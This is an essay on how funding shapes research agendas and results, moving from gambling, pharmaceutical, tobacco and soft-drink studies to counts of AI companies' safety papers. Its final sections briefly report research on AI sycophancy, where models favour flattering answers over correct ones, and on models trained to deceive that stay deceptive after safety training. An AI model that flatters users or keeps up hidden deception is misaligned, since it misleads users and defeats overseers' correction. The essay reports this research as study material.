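In August 2023 the University of Sydney (2023) announced a Centre of Excellence in Gambling Research, with A$600,000 from the International Center. AAP's *Independence concerns over gambling-funded research hub* lists a further A$180,000 from Entain Australia, which runs the betting brands Ladbrokes and Neds, A$50,000 from the bookmaker Sportsbet, and A$100,000 from an Australian Research Council centre. Gambling companies and the body they finance supplied about 89% of the A$930,000 total. The university also promised support of its own.

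Sally Gainsbury, the psychologist who leads the centre, said that operators would also share records of gambling behaviour, with customers' identities removed, and let researchers test interventions in live trials. The centre wants to use messages and "consumer-focused tools" to encourage better habits before gamblers reach a crisis. This could be useful because, according to Gainsbury's earlier research, about 1% of adults in Western countries have disordered gambling and another 4% have serious problems short of that, but fewer than one in ten seek professional help.

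This arrangement removes the obstacle that stopped many of the researchers in "Fair Game", but it also makes the centre dependent on what operators will agree to test. A company may gladly test a new warning message but has reason to refuse a trial that halves the maximum bet, since the trial itself would cost it revenue. If operators share only customers' records, research could also come to focus on gamblers, much as limited access led social media research to focus on users.

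A University of Sydney spokeswoman told AAP that funders could not take part in the conduct or outcomes of the research, and that all of it had to pass the ethics committee. The university also has an expert committee to oversee its gambling research unit and a second committee of consumers. These rules are aimed mainly at outcome bias. Samantha Thomas of Deakin University, who co-authored the interviews with people harmed by gambling, conceded that the centre might have the best ethical structures available. But she objected that companies fund only a certain type of research, which has not always helped to change how the industry behaves. The Australian Medical Association wanted the university to review its approval of the deal, according to Vixio's *Doctors' Lobby Slams US Industry Funding For Sydney Gambling Clinic* (2023).

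Researchers at the University of Sydney had taken industry money before. Honi Soit (2019), the university's student newspaper, reported that a clinic then led by Alex Blaszczynski, one of the Reno authors, had received almost $2.5 million since 2016 from an association of clubs, a gambling technology trade body and the slot machine maker Aristocrat. Blaszczynski told the newspaper that companies had no input into a study's design, that the university kept the data, and that researchers did not need the industry's approval before submitting a paper. He said government contracts did require approval before submission.

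Blaszczynski's main argument for working with companies was that researchers need to study gamblers risking their own money in real venues to draw valid conclusions about gambling, and they cannot do so without the industry. Machines that have not reached the market are even harder to study independently.

Other funders were also scarce. Cassidy and colleagues found that national research councils in Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States expected specialised gambling charities to pay for this research, while universities pressed their staff to bring in outside money. A group of experts complained that Britain had too little research on problem gambling and that the industry often funded what there was (University of Cambridge, *Industry funding potentially compromising gambling addiction research, say experts*, 2022).

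In response to the argument about data, Thomas said that regulators should make operators' records available to independent researchers. This would remove the strongest reason for partnership, but only a government can arrange it. Until one does, a researcher who turns down a partnership with a company may have to do without its data.

### What researchers studied

Counts of published work confirm that psychology has been prominent in gambling research. *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments* (Baxter, Hilbrecht and Wheaton, 2019) summarises three earlier counts. In the first, which covered 1,277 publications from 1964 to 1999, the largest category was "Cognition or Personality". In the second, which covered 2,246 publications up to 2003, the most common keywords, apart from gambling itself, were pathological gambling, risk taking, decision making and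 addiction. Both counts used only psychology and medicine databases, which would make those subjects look more dominant than they were, and both included experiments that used a gambling game to study decisions in general. The third count, which drew on 9,128 articles, showed that public policy and technology had received more attention in the decade before 2016.

Baxter and colleagues then examined 1,424 articles from Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published between 2008 and 2017, and sorted them by eight factors that contribute to harmful gambling. Four were general (cultural, social, psychological and biological), and four concerned gambling itself: its environment, people's exposure to it, the types of game, and resources such as treatment. Psychological and biological research dominated in Canada. Australia and New Zealand devoted a larger share of their research to the gambling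 environment and exposure, and New Zealand, whose law treats gambling as a public health matter, gave more attention to treatment and other resources.

This pattern is some evidence that company money was not the only reason researchers focused on the gambler. Private businesses run most gambling in Australia, while in Canada provincial governments run casinos and online gambling. Baxter and colleagues suggest that researchers in places with government-operated gambling tend to study the individual's responsibility. A government that earns money from gambling has much the same interest as a company in blaming the gambler, so these findings fit a broader theory that whoever profits from gambling can influence the research agenda. Three countries are too few to test that theory. Ontario's research centre, the world's largest funder of gambling research from 2000 to 2013, could also have skewed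 Canada's total.

The most striking figures on industry ties come from *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health* (Tompson, Alkasaby and colleagues, 2024), an umbrella review (a review of other reviews). The team looked for reviews of measures that change what harmful industries sell or do, and excluded attempts to educate consumers. For most industries, they read each review's funding statement and then searched for undeclared ties among its leading authors.

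| Industry | Reviews checked | Reviews with no industry link found |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 35 | 35 |
| Alcohol | 24 | 19 |
| Gambling | 14 | 0 |
| Pesticides | 2 | 0 |

The 14 gambling reviews with industry links varied in how close those links were. Operators paid directly for three of them. Five more received money from bodies such as GambleAware, which receive funds from gambling. The other six were linked through their authors, for example by consultancy work or funding for other research. Three of the 14 had links that their authors had not declared.

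Tompson and colleagues attribute the narrowness of gambling research to industry funding, but their review only partly supports this. Several of the gambling reviews did examine changes to the product, such as pop-up messages. Few examined limits on marketing or measures to make gambling less affordable, whereas alcohol researchers had reviewed a wide range of such policies. None of the gambling reviews measured effects on anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide, but neither did any of the 35 tobacco reviews, so industry links cannot fully explain that gap. Because every gambling review had an industry link, Tompson and colleagues could not compare them with independent reviews to see whether other researchers would have studied bolder measures.

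## Tests for biased results in gambling, medicine, tobacco and soft drinks

Two studies have compared gambling research by funder, and neither found that industry money affected the results. They are the strongest evidence against the critics. Both came from the same team, which included the three researchers who introduced the Reno model.

### Two comparisons of gambling studies

Ladouceur, Shaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Responsible Gambling Research and Industry Funding Biases*, examined 29 studies of responsible gambling measures, such as pop-up messages and schemes that let gamblers ban themselves. They had selected these from 2,548 articles for an earlier review because each met at least one standard of rigour, such as having a comparison group. They compared the studies by funder on eight characteristics, including the type of measure, the use of a comparison group and the year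 of publication, and found no statistically significant differences.

This comparison could have missed even a large difference. About a third of the studies did not disclose who paid for them, which left about 20 to divide among industry, governments, nonprofit bodies and public health agencies. The team also set a strict threshold, counting a difference only if the probability of one that large arising by chance was below 0.25%. A common correction for running eight tests is to divide the standard 5% threshold by eight, which gives about 0.63%. If nine of ten industry-funded studies lacked a comparison group, but only two of ten other studies did, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be about 0.55% under Fisher's exact test, which the team used. That difference would have met the common threshold but not the team's.

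Casino money may also have been on both sides of the comparison, because the team classed the National Center for Responsible Gaming, the casinos' own research fund, as a nonprofit rather than as industry. Government money raises a similar problem. In *Funding of Gambling Research*, Kim, Dobson and Hodgins call Canada's federal and provincial governments "gambling purveyors" because they both regulate legal gambling and benefit from it. Ladouceur and colleagues warn that their result does not show that funding has no effect.

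For a later and much larger comparison, *Gambling Research and Funding Biases* (2019), Paige Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues collected 1,731 studies published between January 2008 and August 2018 in four gambling journals and 14 addiction journals. They kept the 720 that were quantitative and had a clear hypothesis about gambling, then recorded whether each confirmed, partly confirmed or rejected its hypothesis. Industry-funded studies were no more likely than the rest to do any of these. They were more likely to include a conflict-of-interest statement, which is a point in their favour. In the abstract of a later correction, the team acknowledged errors in the paper but did not identify them.

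Five lottery operators (from Switzerland, Britain, France, Quebec and Belgium) and ClubsNSW, an association of Australian clubs, funded this study. The researchers disclosed the funding and wrote that they did not consider it a conflict of interest. The funding is a good reason for researchers without such ties to repeat the test, though it does not make the result wrong.

A bigger problem is that a result can confirm a researcher's hypothesis without favouring the funder. If a researcher predicts that faster machines increase losses and the study confirms it, the result is bad news for the manufacturer. Suppose companies fund ten studies to test the hypothesis that a warning message reduces losses, while other funders support ten to test the hypothesis that faster machines increase them. If eight studies in each set confirm their hypothesis, the confirmation rates are identical, but eight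 of the ten company-funded studies suit the industry, compared with two of the ten others.

Neither comparison tests agenda bias. Ladouceur and colleagues checked whether different funders supported different types of measure, but all 29 studies were about responsible gambling, so the comparison could not show whether companies avoided other subjects. The larger comparison measured how often studies confirmed their hypotheses, not which hypotheses companies would pay to test. GREO advised caution about both results because bias can enter research in many ways.

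### The defence of industry-funded research

In *Gambling Research and Industry Funding*, Collins, Shaffer and colleagues (2019) used the two comparisons to defend researchers who accept industry money. They wrote that no empirical study had yet shown industry-funded gambling research to be biased or methodologically flawed. They also described the smaller comparison as a test of study outcomes, but none of the eight characteristics compared was an outcome.

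Their main argument, which does not depend on those comparisons, is that readers should judge a study by whether its evidence is sound, whether its conclusions follow, whether it treats other interpretations fairly and whether its recommendations have a good ethical basis. Someone who rejects a study because of its funder skips these questions. They add that such rejections do harm. One academic withdrew an excellent chapter from a book on responsible gambling after learning that the industry had helped to pay for the book. A European treatment centre stopped inviting a specialist to train its staff because the specialist had written a report for the national lottery, even though the report only recommended more research.

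Collins and colleagues also think government money deserves as much suspicion as industry money. They say the European Commission told one of them to gather evidence for a liberal gambling policy that would create jobs. The researcher replied that gambling tends to destroy jobs and that many Europeans would dislike a policy that encouraged it. Officials said to leave out the second point, and the project collapsed. In 2017–2018 Australia's education minister refused 11 humanities grants worth A$4.2 million that had passed peer review, arguing that taxpayers would prefer other research.

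The account by Collins and colleagues also contains evidence of industry influence. Some of the authors say that no gambling company ever tried to change their research, but one was pressed to alter advice to a government committee or lose funding for an educational organisation. The passage is about gambling companies but doesn't name who made the threat. The same author suggests that there may have been no interference at other times because funders did not ask for projects likely to produce very unwelcome findings, or because the author turned such projects down. One example of such a finding is that fast machines with high prizes are much less safe in many small venues than in a few large ones. This lack of interference is how agenda bias would look to someone working in the field. Collins and colleagues also expect both companies and governments to avoid funding researchers known for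 strong advocacy, which is selection by funding.

In *Potential sources of bias in the reporting and interpretation of gambling research*, Delfabbro, King and Blaszczynski (2020) accused the critics of bias in turn. Governments in Australia, New Zealand and Britain fund many gambling research projects with the stated aim of reducing harm, which gives researchers a reason to find harm and recommend action. Some contracts let officials approve or change a report before publication. The three researchers also objected to loaded phrases such as "coercive commodities", and to statistics that make a small problem sound large. Their example is an estimate that 0.9% of British children aged 11 to 15 were problem gamblers, which another team also expressed as 31,000 young people.

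The choice of statistic can also make harm look small. Delfabbro and colleagues stress that about 1% of Australian adults are problem gamblers, but by their own figures, 15% to 20% of people who play gambling machines weekly are likely to have problems. The second figure is more useful for judging the machines. Delfabbro and colleagues took their examples of exaggeration from papers and from their own work as peer reviewers, and did not count how often each side exaggerates.

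*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* replies to the argument that everyone is biased. It argues that every researcher has convictions and a career to protect, but a sponsor's money amplifies whichever interests match the sponsor's own. This is a strong reply to the claim that a critic's dislike of gambling is equivalent to a casino's grant, but a weaker one to Delfabbro and colleagues' point about governments, since a government that pays only for research on reducing harm also amplifies one set of interests.

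Delfabbro and colleagues also object to comparisons with tobacco, because cigarettes endanger everyone who smokes them while most gamblers are not harmed. This difference matters more for regulation than for research bias, because a company can profit from favorable research whether its product harms all its users or only a few. The most thorough evidence of outcome bias comes from medicine, where the products often help people.

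### Drug and device trials

Bias is easier to test for in medicine than in gambling research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare their funding and that trials within one area are often similar enough to combine. The result the manufacturer wants is also usually clear. Researchers have published hundreds of comparisons since the mid-1990s. The Cochrane review included 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials, and its reviewers pooled the comparisons that reported their data in compatible ways.

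| What the reviewers compared | Sponsored studies relative to others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

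A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could have been either more or less favourable than independent ones.

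These are associations, and part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when earlier tests have gone well, so its products might succeed more often even in fair trials. But that would not explain why sponsored studies were less likely to reach conclusions that matched their own results, as the last row of the table shows, because testing a promising drug gives nobody a reason to overstate what the trial found.

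Poor methods do not explain the gap either, since sponsored trials did no worse on the standard quality checks. Those checks assess how well a trial answered its question, but not whether the question was useful. A company can test a new painkiller against a placebo with flawless methods and never find out whether it beats a cheap older drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. It also reports discrepancies between the plans for some company-sponsored trials and what the companies published, which a checklist that relies on the published article can easily miss.

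*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found this difference, in 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. All the trials had some industry funding, so the comparison is between full and partial industry funding. Highly cited trials may also be more successful than most.

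### Reviews of passive smoking and sweetened drinks

Review articles allow a more direct test, because reviewers working at about the same time can draw on much the same evidence. If reviewers with industry ties reach different conclusions from the others, differences between the products studied cannot explain it.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero applied this test to tobacco in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They gathered 106 reviews, and two assessors graded the quality of each without knowing who had written it. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews and concluded in 29 of them (94%) that passive smoking was not harmful. Other authors concluded this in only ten of 75 reviews (13%). After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that tobacco ties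 were the only factor associated with finding passive smoking harmless, with an odds ratio of 88. Odds ratios look dramatic when an outcome is common. In percentages, the conclusion was about seven times as frequent among authors with ties.

In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues ran a similar test on research into sugary drinks and weight gain. They found 17 systematic reviews published up to August 2013, which reached 18 conclusions because one review treated adults and children separately. Two researchers classified each conclusion without knowing about the funding or the authors' ties, and a third recorded the ties. Five of the six conclusions from reviewers who declared ties to food companies were that the evidence did not establish a connection with weight gain, compared with two of the other 12.

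That makes a risk ratio of 5, but the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 19.3 because there were so few reviews. The ratio barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the year, the standing of the journal or whether the reviewers had pooled their data, but they did not adjust for an overall quality grade. Poor searching occurred on both sides, since two reviews without industry ties and one with industry funding had missed some of the available literature. The reviews also differed widely in which original studies they included, and their stated criteria explained only part of the difference. A reviewer who wants to doubt a connection can choose stricter criteria, or demand more proof before calling the evidence sufficient, without breaking any rule of good reviewing.

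A difference between funded and unfunded reviewers does not show which group is biased. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that the unfunded reviewers could have been the biased group. They think this less likely because the largest and best randomised trials in children, published around the end of the study period, supported a link between soft drinks and weight gain.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and checks their quality, which the sugar study did not do. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had a high risk of bias by the usual criteria, but so did 20 of the 23 without industry sponsors. The two groups were about equally poor by that measure, yet their results were very different.

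| Subject of the reviews | Suited the industry, among reviews with industry ties | Suited the industry, among other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 |
| Sugary drinks and weight | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
| Artificially sweetened drinks and weight | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 |

All three comparisons show only associations, because nobody assigned reviewers to funders at random. A tobacco company could have hired scientists who already doubted that smoke harmed bystanders. Internal documents can help settle what happened. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* argues that outsiders can only examine how tobacco companies developed and presented favourable science because millions of pages of the companies' files became public. No such files were available for the two drinks comparisons.

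Overlapping groups of researchers produced much of this evidence, as in gambling. Bero co-wrote both the passive-smoking study and the Cochrane review. But other teams had already reached results similar to the Cochrane review's, whereas one team made both gambling comparisons.

Researchers could test gambling studies the way Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues tested research on sugary drinks. They would take a single question, such as whether faster machines increase harm, and have people who did not know who funded each study judge whether its answer suited the industry. The test may be impossible for now for reviews of measures that change gambling products, because Tompson and colleagues found an industry link in every such review they checked.

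### Research agendas and Coca-Cola

Evidence that industry biases the choice of research questions is broader than evidence that it biases results, but less exact. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri, Bero and others of 36 articles on how companies affect the choice of research questions. The articles covered tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol.

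Nineteen of the articles showed that industry tends to fund research on things it can sell. Medical companies funded research on drugs and devices. Food companies funded research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, which let them advertise manufactured foods containing those nutrients as healthy. These patterns are associations, and some are unsurprising, since a drug company has little reason to fund research on walking. They become a problem when nobody else funds the research that companies neglect.

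Seven articles used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents revealed companies' plans to build research agendas that would support their positions on policy and protect them from lawsuits, and to spread those agendas through conferences and committees. These documents are better evidence of cause because they record what companies intended and some of what they did. The remaining ten articles reported researchers' experiences and opinions. Researchers with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, but they disagreed about how much say industry should have. Those who accepted its money tended to be more comfortable with its role.

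Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise is the best-documented example from the food industry. Obesity depends on how much energy people take in and how much they use, so a drinks company gains if scientists concentrate on energy use. When Fabbri, Bero and Taylor Holland looked for lists of research that food companies had funded, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars gave enough detail to analyse. More than 40% of the projects concerned physical activity, while about 10% concerned highly processed foods. In *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, the three researchers concede that companies will naturally sponsor research that suits their commercial interests, but they want the public health community to keep questioning the value of that research to the public.

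The 40% figure does not show whether scientists would have studied exercise without Coca-Cola, but the company's internal documents show its purpose. Coca-Cola proposed and supported the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who promoted balancing calories eaten against calories burned. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community* quotes an internal proposal under which the network would reduce obesity through "the science of energy balance". The emails, however, describe the network as a "weapon" that would "change the conversation" about obesity while appearing to outsiders as an honest broker. One of the network's leading members said there was almost no compelling evidence that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity.

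The effect of industry money is easier to trace at a scientific conference. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* describes a $100,000 donation to the 2012 International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health. In an email, the Coca-Cola executive Rhona Applebaum wrote that sponsorship had given the company two panels, which it had no part in designing "other than suggesting a topic area". The panels covered sedentary behaviour and the future of physical activity policy. In *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*, Wood, Ruskin and Sacks (2020) examined emails about the 2012 and 2014 congresses. They found that the company had discussed with researchers it sponsored which topics they should present, and concluded that it wanted to shift blame for obesity from its drinks to inactivity and personal choice. The money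 affected the agenda of the conference, but not necessarily that of the field, because the speakers may have been studying exercise long before Coca-Cola supported them.

Coca-Cola began publishing lists of the researchers it funded in 2015. The lists named 218 people. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, compared them with studies from 2008 to 2016 that acknowledged the company's money. According to *The physical activity and nutrition-related corporate social responsibility initiatives*, which summarises their results, 471 authors of 128 studies were missing from the company's American list.

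## What AI companies' own safety research covers

Frontier AI companies fund outside research on the safety of their products and also do a good deal of it themselves. Since 2024, several teams have counted the companies' own safety papers by topic to see what they study and neglect. A low count for a topic does not by itself show agenda bias, in which the companies' interests determine what they study, because university researchers neglect many of the same topics.

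### What three companies had reason to study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorises 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Training models on human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs for 13%, and tests for dangerous abilities for 11%. One paper used "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave to study the misbehaviour. No paper was mainly about "control", meaning ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing harm.

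The three researchers then asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Research on model organisms offers much less. It can alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may find it harder to defend against a negligence claim. Delaney and colleagues expected the topic to remain unattractive to AI companies in general, although they thought Anthropic might continue to study it. They warned that progress could be slow without money or work from governments, philanthropists, universities or civil society.

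Incentives do not explain the whole pattern. Interpretability was the second most common topic, though it does little for a company's public image. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the company's values and history. They also found no particular reason for companies to avoid research on control, which was then very new. They left out research on harm from products already in use, so their count cannot show whether companies neglected it.

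### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included products in use and compared companies with universities. It drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI (mainly models that produce text) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and at six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington.

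To find the safety research, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", which removed about half the papers. It then used an OpenAI language model to pick out the papers that were really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178, and used a language model to assign each of these to one of eight categories. The team does not report checking these labels against human readers, and it gives the model different names in different places, which makes the work harder to repeat. Allowing only one category per paper also hid some research on the risks of products in use, because several papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were counted under alignment.

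The team divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. This keeps a company from getting full credit for a large collaboration that included one employee. But the method ignores funding, so a Stanford paper paid for by Google would count entirely as university research. With credit divided this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Safety and reliability made up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety as a whole.

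Company papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for university papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found a similar advantage for industry-funded AI papers. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties had about twice the impact of others, but could not tell whether this came from better data, publicity or the researchers themselves.

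Citations are an uncertain measure of influence, since a researcher may cite a company's paper only because it describes the model being tested. A few papers can also dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues counted 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's research, but noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment (making models behave as people intend) and about testing and evaluating models, usually before release. The companies published little on policy or on the risks of products in use. They paid less attention to ethics and bias than they once had, leaving that subject largely to universities. These findings are based on counts of published work, and companies may study more than they publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was keeping results from competitors.

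### The 4% and 6% figures

Strauss and colleagues report that 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) dealt with high-risk uses and problems of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578). These are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. They come from a separate keyword search, which also picked up papers that had little to do with risk. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research.

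Dividing the team's counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and addictiveness | 4 | 4 |
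| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies published relatively more than the universities on accuracy, which matters to paying customers, and less on medicine, finance and misinformation. The rates were almost equal on behaviour, the topic closest to the design of a gambling machine because it concerns how a product acts on its user. If commercial interest were the main reason for neglecting behaviour, universities should have studied it at a much higher rate than companies did. They did not, but the numbers are small (about six company papers and 16 university papers), and none of these papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

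The difference between 4% and 6% is therefore weak evidence that company ownership caused the neglect. The decline of company research on ethics and bias is better evidence, because the universities' work shows that the subject can be studied. Even so, companies did not drop the issue entirely. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the technical documents for seven families of AI models and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start. But such a document may describe a product test without contributing research that others can build on.

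### Ten papers out of 18,000

Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 for research on how AI affects its users' minds. They were interested in addiction and in deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. In 2025, about 2,000 of some 18,000 papers concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned cognitive or mental-health threats. They found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction.

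This method probably missed some relevant papers. The published search terms include "mental", "emotional", "deskill" and "over-reliance", but not "sycophancy", "loneliness", "companion" or "attachment". The search would also miss papers that discussed dependence only in their main text. Chalkidis and Søgaard used narrower terms for the conferences than for the company documents, because there were too many papers to check every match by hand. They describe the results as general trends rather than precise numbers. Even if the search missed nine of every ten relevant papers, the true number would be about 100, or 0.6% of the total.

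The choice of conferences matters more, because these are technical meetings and much of the research that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite on deskilling and addiction appeared elsewhere, including in a gastroenterology journal and a marketing journal. The ten papers therefore show that AI engineers rarely studied these harms, not that scientists in general ignored them.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader count. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers studied people, compared with about 10% of the ethics papers. Only 0.8% used evidence from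 deployed systems, compared with about 5% of the ethics papers.

Part of this contrast follows from Silva's definitions, which limited safety to work on highly capable systems, misuse and catastrophic risk, and placed most research on social bias under ethics. But even the safety papers included little on the dangers this definition emphasised, with only 28 on control, deception, dangerous abilities and biological risk combined. The count included only main conference papers, not workshops, preprints or company reports. It also combined companies and universities, so it gives a newer picture of the field but not a newer comparison between the two.

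### Influence on universities or a shared cause

Chalkidis and Søgaard give five explanations for what researchers study, and say that the list rests heavily on their own perception:

- Companies give priority to harms that the law already covers.
- They work on problems that affect whether customers trust their products and feel comfortable using them.
- A violent or sexual answer is easy to identify in a transcript, while a slow loss of skill is not.
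- Researchers who need to publish choose problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Universities follow the industry's lead because it has the money, computing power and staff.

Universities would find harms difficult to measure and face pressure to publish even if they had no contact with AI companies. Other shared causes are also plausible. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about human extinction drew attention to the model itself, first at companies and then at university centres. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work in separate groups, so methods for studying people may spread slowly between them.

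Some researchers describe such obstacles. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them at universities, and interviewed 17. The main barriers they reported to studying people were a lack of time, money and participants. Technical researchers also tended to value such studies less than other respondents did. These findings support the idea of a shared cause, but the respondents were volunteers. The shortage of money also raises the question of who funds the work.

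It is also plausible that universities follow the industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2026 analysis) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024. A university team that studies those models depends on what their makers release. It can run a public benchmark on a chatbot, but it cannot follow the chatbot's users for a year unless it recruits them itself or the company shares its records. If a lack of records explains why universities neglect products in use, the companies are partly responsible, even if they have never funded or spoken to the researchers.

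One way to separate these explanations is to compare topics by how easy they are to study and how unwelcome the results would be to companies. If company influence dominates, we would expect universities to avoid unwelcome topics even when they are easy to study, whereas if difficulty dominates, we would expect them to avoid hard topics even when no company would mind the results. Research on bias counts against a strong version of the influence theory. It can embarrass companies, but ready-made datasets make it easier to study, and Silva counted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, nearly as many as on all of AI safety.

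Timing could also show whether universities follow companies. If they do, their work on a topic should increase after a company publishes a method or releases a model that makes the topic easier to study. If both are responding to a lawsuit or a public scandal, their work should increase at about the same time. New laws could show whether legal duties drive company research. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that China has announced rules for human-like AI services that cover mental-health risks and time limits. If legal duties do drive research, Chinese companies should begin to publish more on dependence than companies elsewhere.

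Investigators could also compare university researchers who have company ties with those who don't, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media. If the two groups studied different topics, the reason could still be that companies chose to fund researchers who already worked on certain topics. If they studied the same topics, companies could still have an indirect influence, because researchers without ties may rely on the same company models and lack access to the same records.

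### Specialisation

Companies may also concentrate on alignment and testing because they are best placed to do that work. Researchers need a frontier model's internal settings, its training data and a great deal of computing power to compare ways of training it, and they need access that only the company can give to test it before release. Delaney and colleagues add that companies can use their unreleased models to help with safety research. If so, universities might sensibly leave this work to the companies and study other questions.

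There is some evidence of such a division in AI research generally. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes universities as focusing on basic research and new algorithms, while companies lean towards applications. Delaney and colleagues wanted funders to consider what companies were already doing, so that public and charitable money would not duplicate it. A gap in company research may therefore be harmless if somebody else fills it.

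Specialisation can explain differences between companies and universities, but not why both neglect some topics. Nor does it explain why companies published so much on interpretability, which Delaney and colleagues thought might suit universities especially well because it does not require the largest models.

This explanation fits research on deployed products even less well. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how models reply and what goes wrong, so if they specialised in whatever their access made possible, they should lead this research as they do alignment research. Strauss and colleagues think companies hold back because such records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and so expose them to lawsuits. Privacy is another possible reason, though companies have found ways to publish from these records. Anthropic built a tool, Clio, to study conversations while protecting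 users' privacy, although it covered only the company's own app and not products that other businesses build on its models. OpenAI worked on a report about how people use ChatGPT, which Chalkidis and Søgaard criticise for counting the benefits of replacing human help without considering the harm.

### Unwelcome findings that companies published

Companies sometimes publish research that reflects badly on their products. Anthropic's work on sycophancy found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes chose a convincing but flattering answer over a correct one. This was awkward for the whole industry, because training on human preferences also makes chatbots pleasant to use. Anthropic researchers also pioneered research on model organisms, despite the weak incentives for such work that Delaney and colleagues identified. In one such study, models trained to deceive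 generally remained deceptive after standard safety training.

Some of these publications are about effects on users, which the conference papers rarely covered. OpenAI collaborated with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, the Clio paper's lead author, reported an experiment with 52 participants on how AI help affects novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster.

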